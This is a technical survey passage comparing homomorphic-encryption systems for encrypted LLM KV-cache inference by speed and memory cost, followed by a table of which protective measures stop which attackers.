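### Computing on an encrypted cache

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the server's hardware, because the server computes on encrypted numbers and only the client has the key to decrypt the result. Most of the systems described here use the CKKS scheme, which packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext. A ciphertext can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it, a slow operation called bootstrapping.

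In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) keep the KV cache encrypted too, and arrange its keys and values so that the server can append new ones without rebuilding the cache. They estimate that Llama-3-8B takes 1.61 minutes to generate one token on an Nvidia A100, for a text of 512 tokens. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours.

This time is the sum of separate measurements of each part of the model, so a complete run could be slower. The model's weights take hundreds of gigabytes in the format the method needs, while the A100 has 80 GB of memory. The encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 GB, roughly 127 times as much as an unencrypted 16-bit cache.

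*ROSETTA* (2026) combines CKKS with a second encryption scheme and reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token on a GPU, across three models and contexts of 512 to 8,000 tokens. In its tests, it was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as Cachemir. Both figures leave out most or all of the prompt processing. For that step, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, using Llama-3-8B with 128 private tokens.

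Cachemir's server can't read the model's scores for the next token, so the client has to decrypt them, pick the token and send it back encrypted each time. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) lets the server pick the token under encryption, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready. Their system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a model about 65 times smaller than Llama-3-8B.

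Letting the client choose the token instead of the server would save only 2.2% of that time. Most of it goes to bootstrapping, which the system does 1,072 times per token at 368 milliseconds each. You et al. needed 18.8 milliseconds per bootstrap on the same type of GPU. The two systems use different settings, but the gap suggests that better software could make Kanpak and Unat's approach much faster. They project 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token for Llama-3-8B with a context of just 32 tokens.

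*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoGen, which instead divides the work between the server and the client. It uses homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplications and secret sharing for most other steps. In secret sharing, each side holds a number from which it cannot work out the true value. If the true value is 10, the server might subtract a random 7 under encryption and keep the 7, while the client decrypts the remaining 3. The two sides then compute the next step together without either learning the 10.

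CryptoGen also uses this method to refresh its cache. The server masks an encrypted key or value with a random number, the client decrypts and re-encrypts the masked value, and the server removes the mask. The client has to stay online throughout. On a 16-core CPU, one of GPT-2's 12 layers took 9.6 seconds with 64 tokens and 65.6 seconds with 512. At that rate, all 12 layers would take about 2 to 13 minutes for each new token.

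| System | Test | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One Llama-3-8B token, estimated | One A100 | 97 seconds |
| *ROSETTA* | One token, three models | GPU | 1.3 to 6.8 minutes |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B prompt with 128 private tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | One GPT-2 small token, chosen by the server | One H100 | 9 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | One GPT-2 token, calculated from one layer | 16-core CPU | 2 to 13 minutes |

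All of these systems are far too slow for a chat service, though someone might accept the wait for a short answer about very sensitive data. They also assume that the server follows the protocol. Homomorphic encryption hides the prompt from a dishonest server but doesn't prove that the server ran the right model.

### Which measure stops which attacker

Several ordinary measures add much less overhead, but each protects the cache along only part of its route. Link encryption protects the cache as it moves between two machines, until the receiving machine decrypts it. Disk encryption protects the cache only when someone removes the drive and the key isn't stored on it. Access control keeps customers from reading each other's caches as long as the checks work, but an administrator can change the permissions.

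Erasing the cache limits how long an attacker has to steal it, but doesn't remove copies someone has already made. Overwriting a file on an SSD may also leave the old data in place, because the drive often writes the new data elsewhere. Destroying the encryption key is more reliable because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten snapshots. If the service derives its keys from a master secret, it has to destroy that secret too, or someone who obtains it could derive the keys again.

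In the table, a disk thief has a drive but no access to the running server, a co-tenant is another customer on the same hardware or store, and a host operator has administrator rights on the machine that runs the model.

| Measure | Network observer | Disk thief | Co-tenant | Host operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Stops | No effect | No effect on stored data | No effect |
| Disk encryption | No effect | Stops, if the key is elsewhere | No effect | No effect |
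| Access control | Helps only if it keeps the observer off the network | No effect | Stops, unless a check is missing or faulty | No effect |
| Erasure | No effect | Stops for data erased before the theft | Stops leaks of leftover data | Limits what is there to copy |
| LMCache encryption | Stops on the way to the store | Stops | Stops in the store, but not in GPU or host memory | No effect if the host has the master key |
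| VeilKV | Stops for protected blocks | Stops | Stops for private blocks in storage | Only if hardware protects the keys and the decrypted cache |
| GPU confidential computing | Only between the virtual machine and the GPU | No effect on caches written to outside disks | Stops | Stops ordinary administrators, but perhaps not physical attacks |
| Confidential computing, with encryption of everything that leaves the virtual machine | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops ordinary administrators, but perhaps not physical attacks |
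| Homomorphic encryption, with or without secret sharing | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops, as long as only the client has the key |
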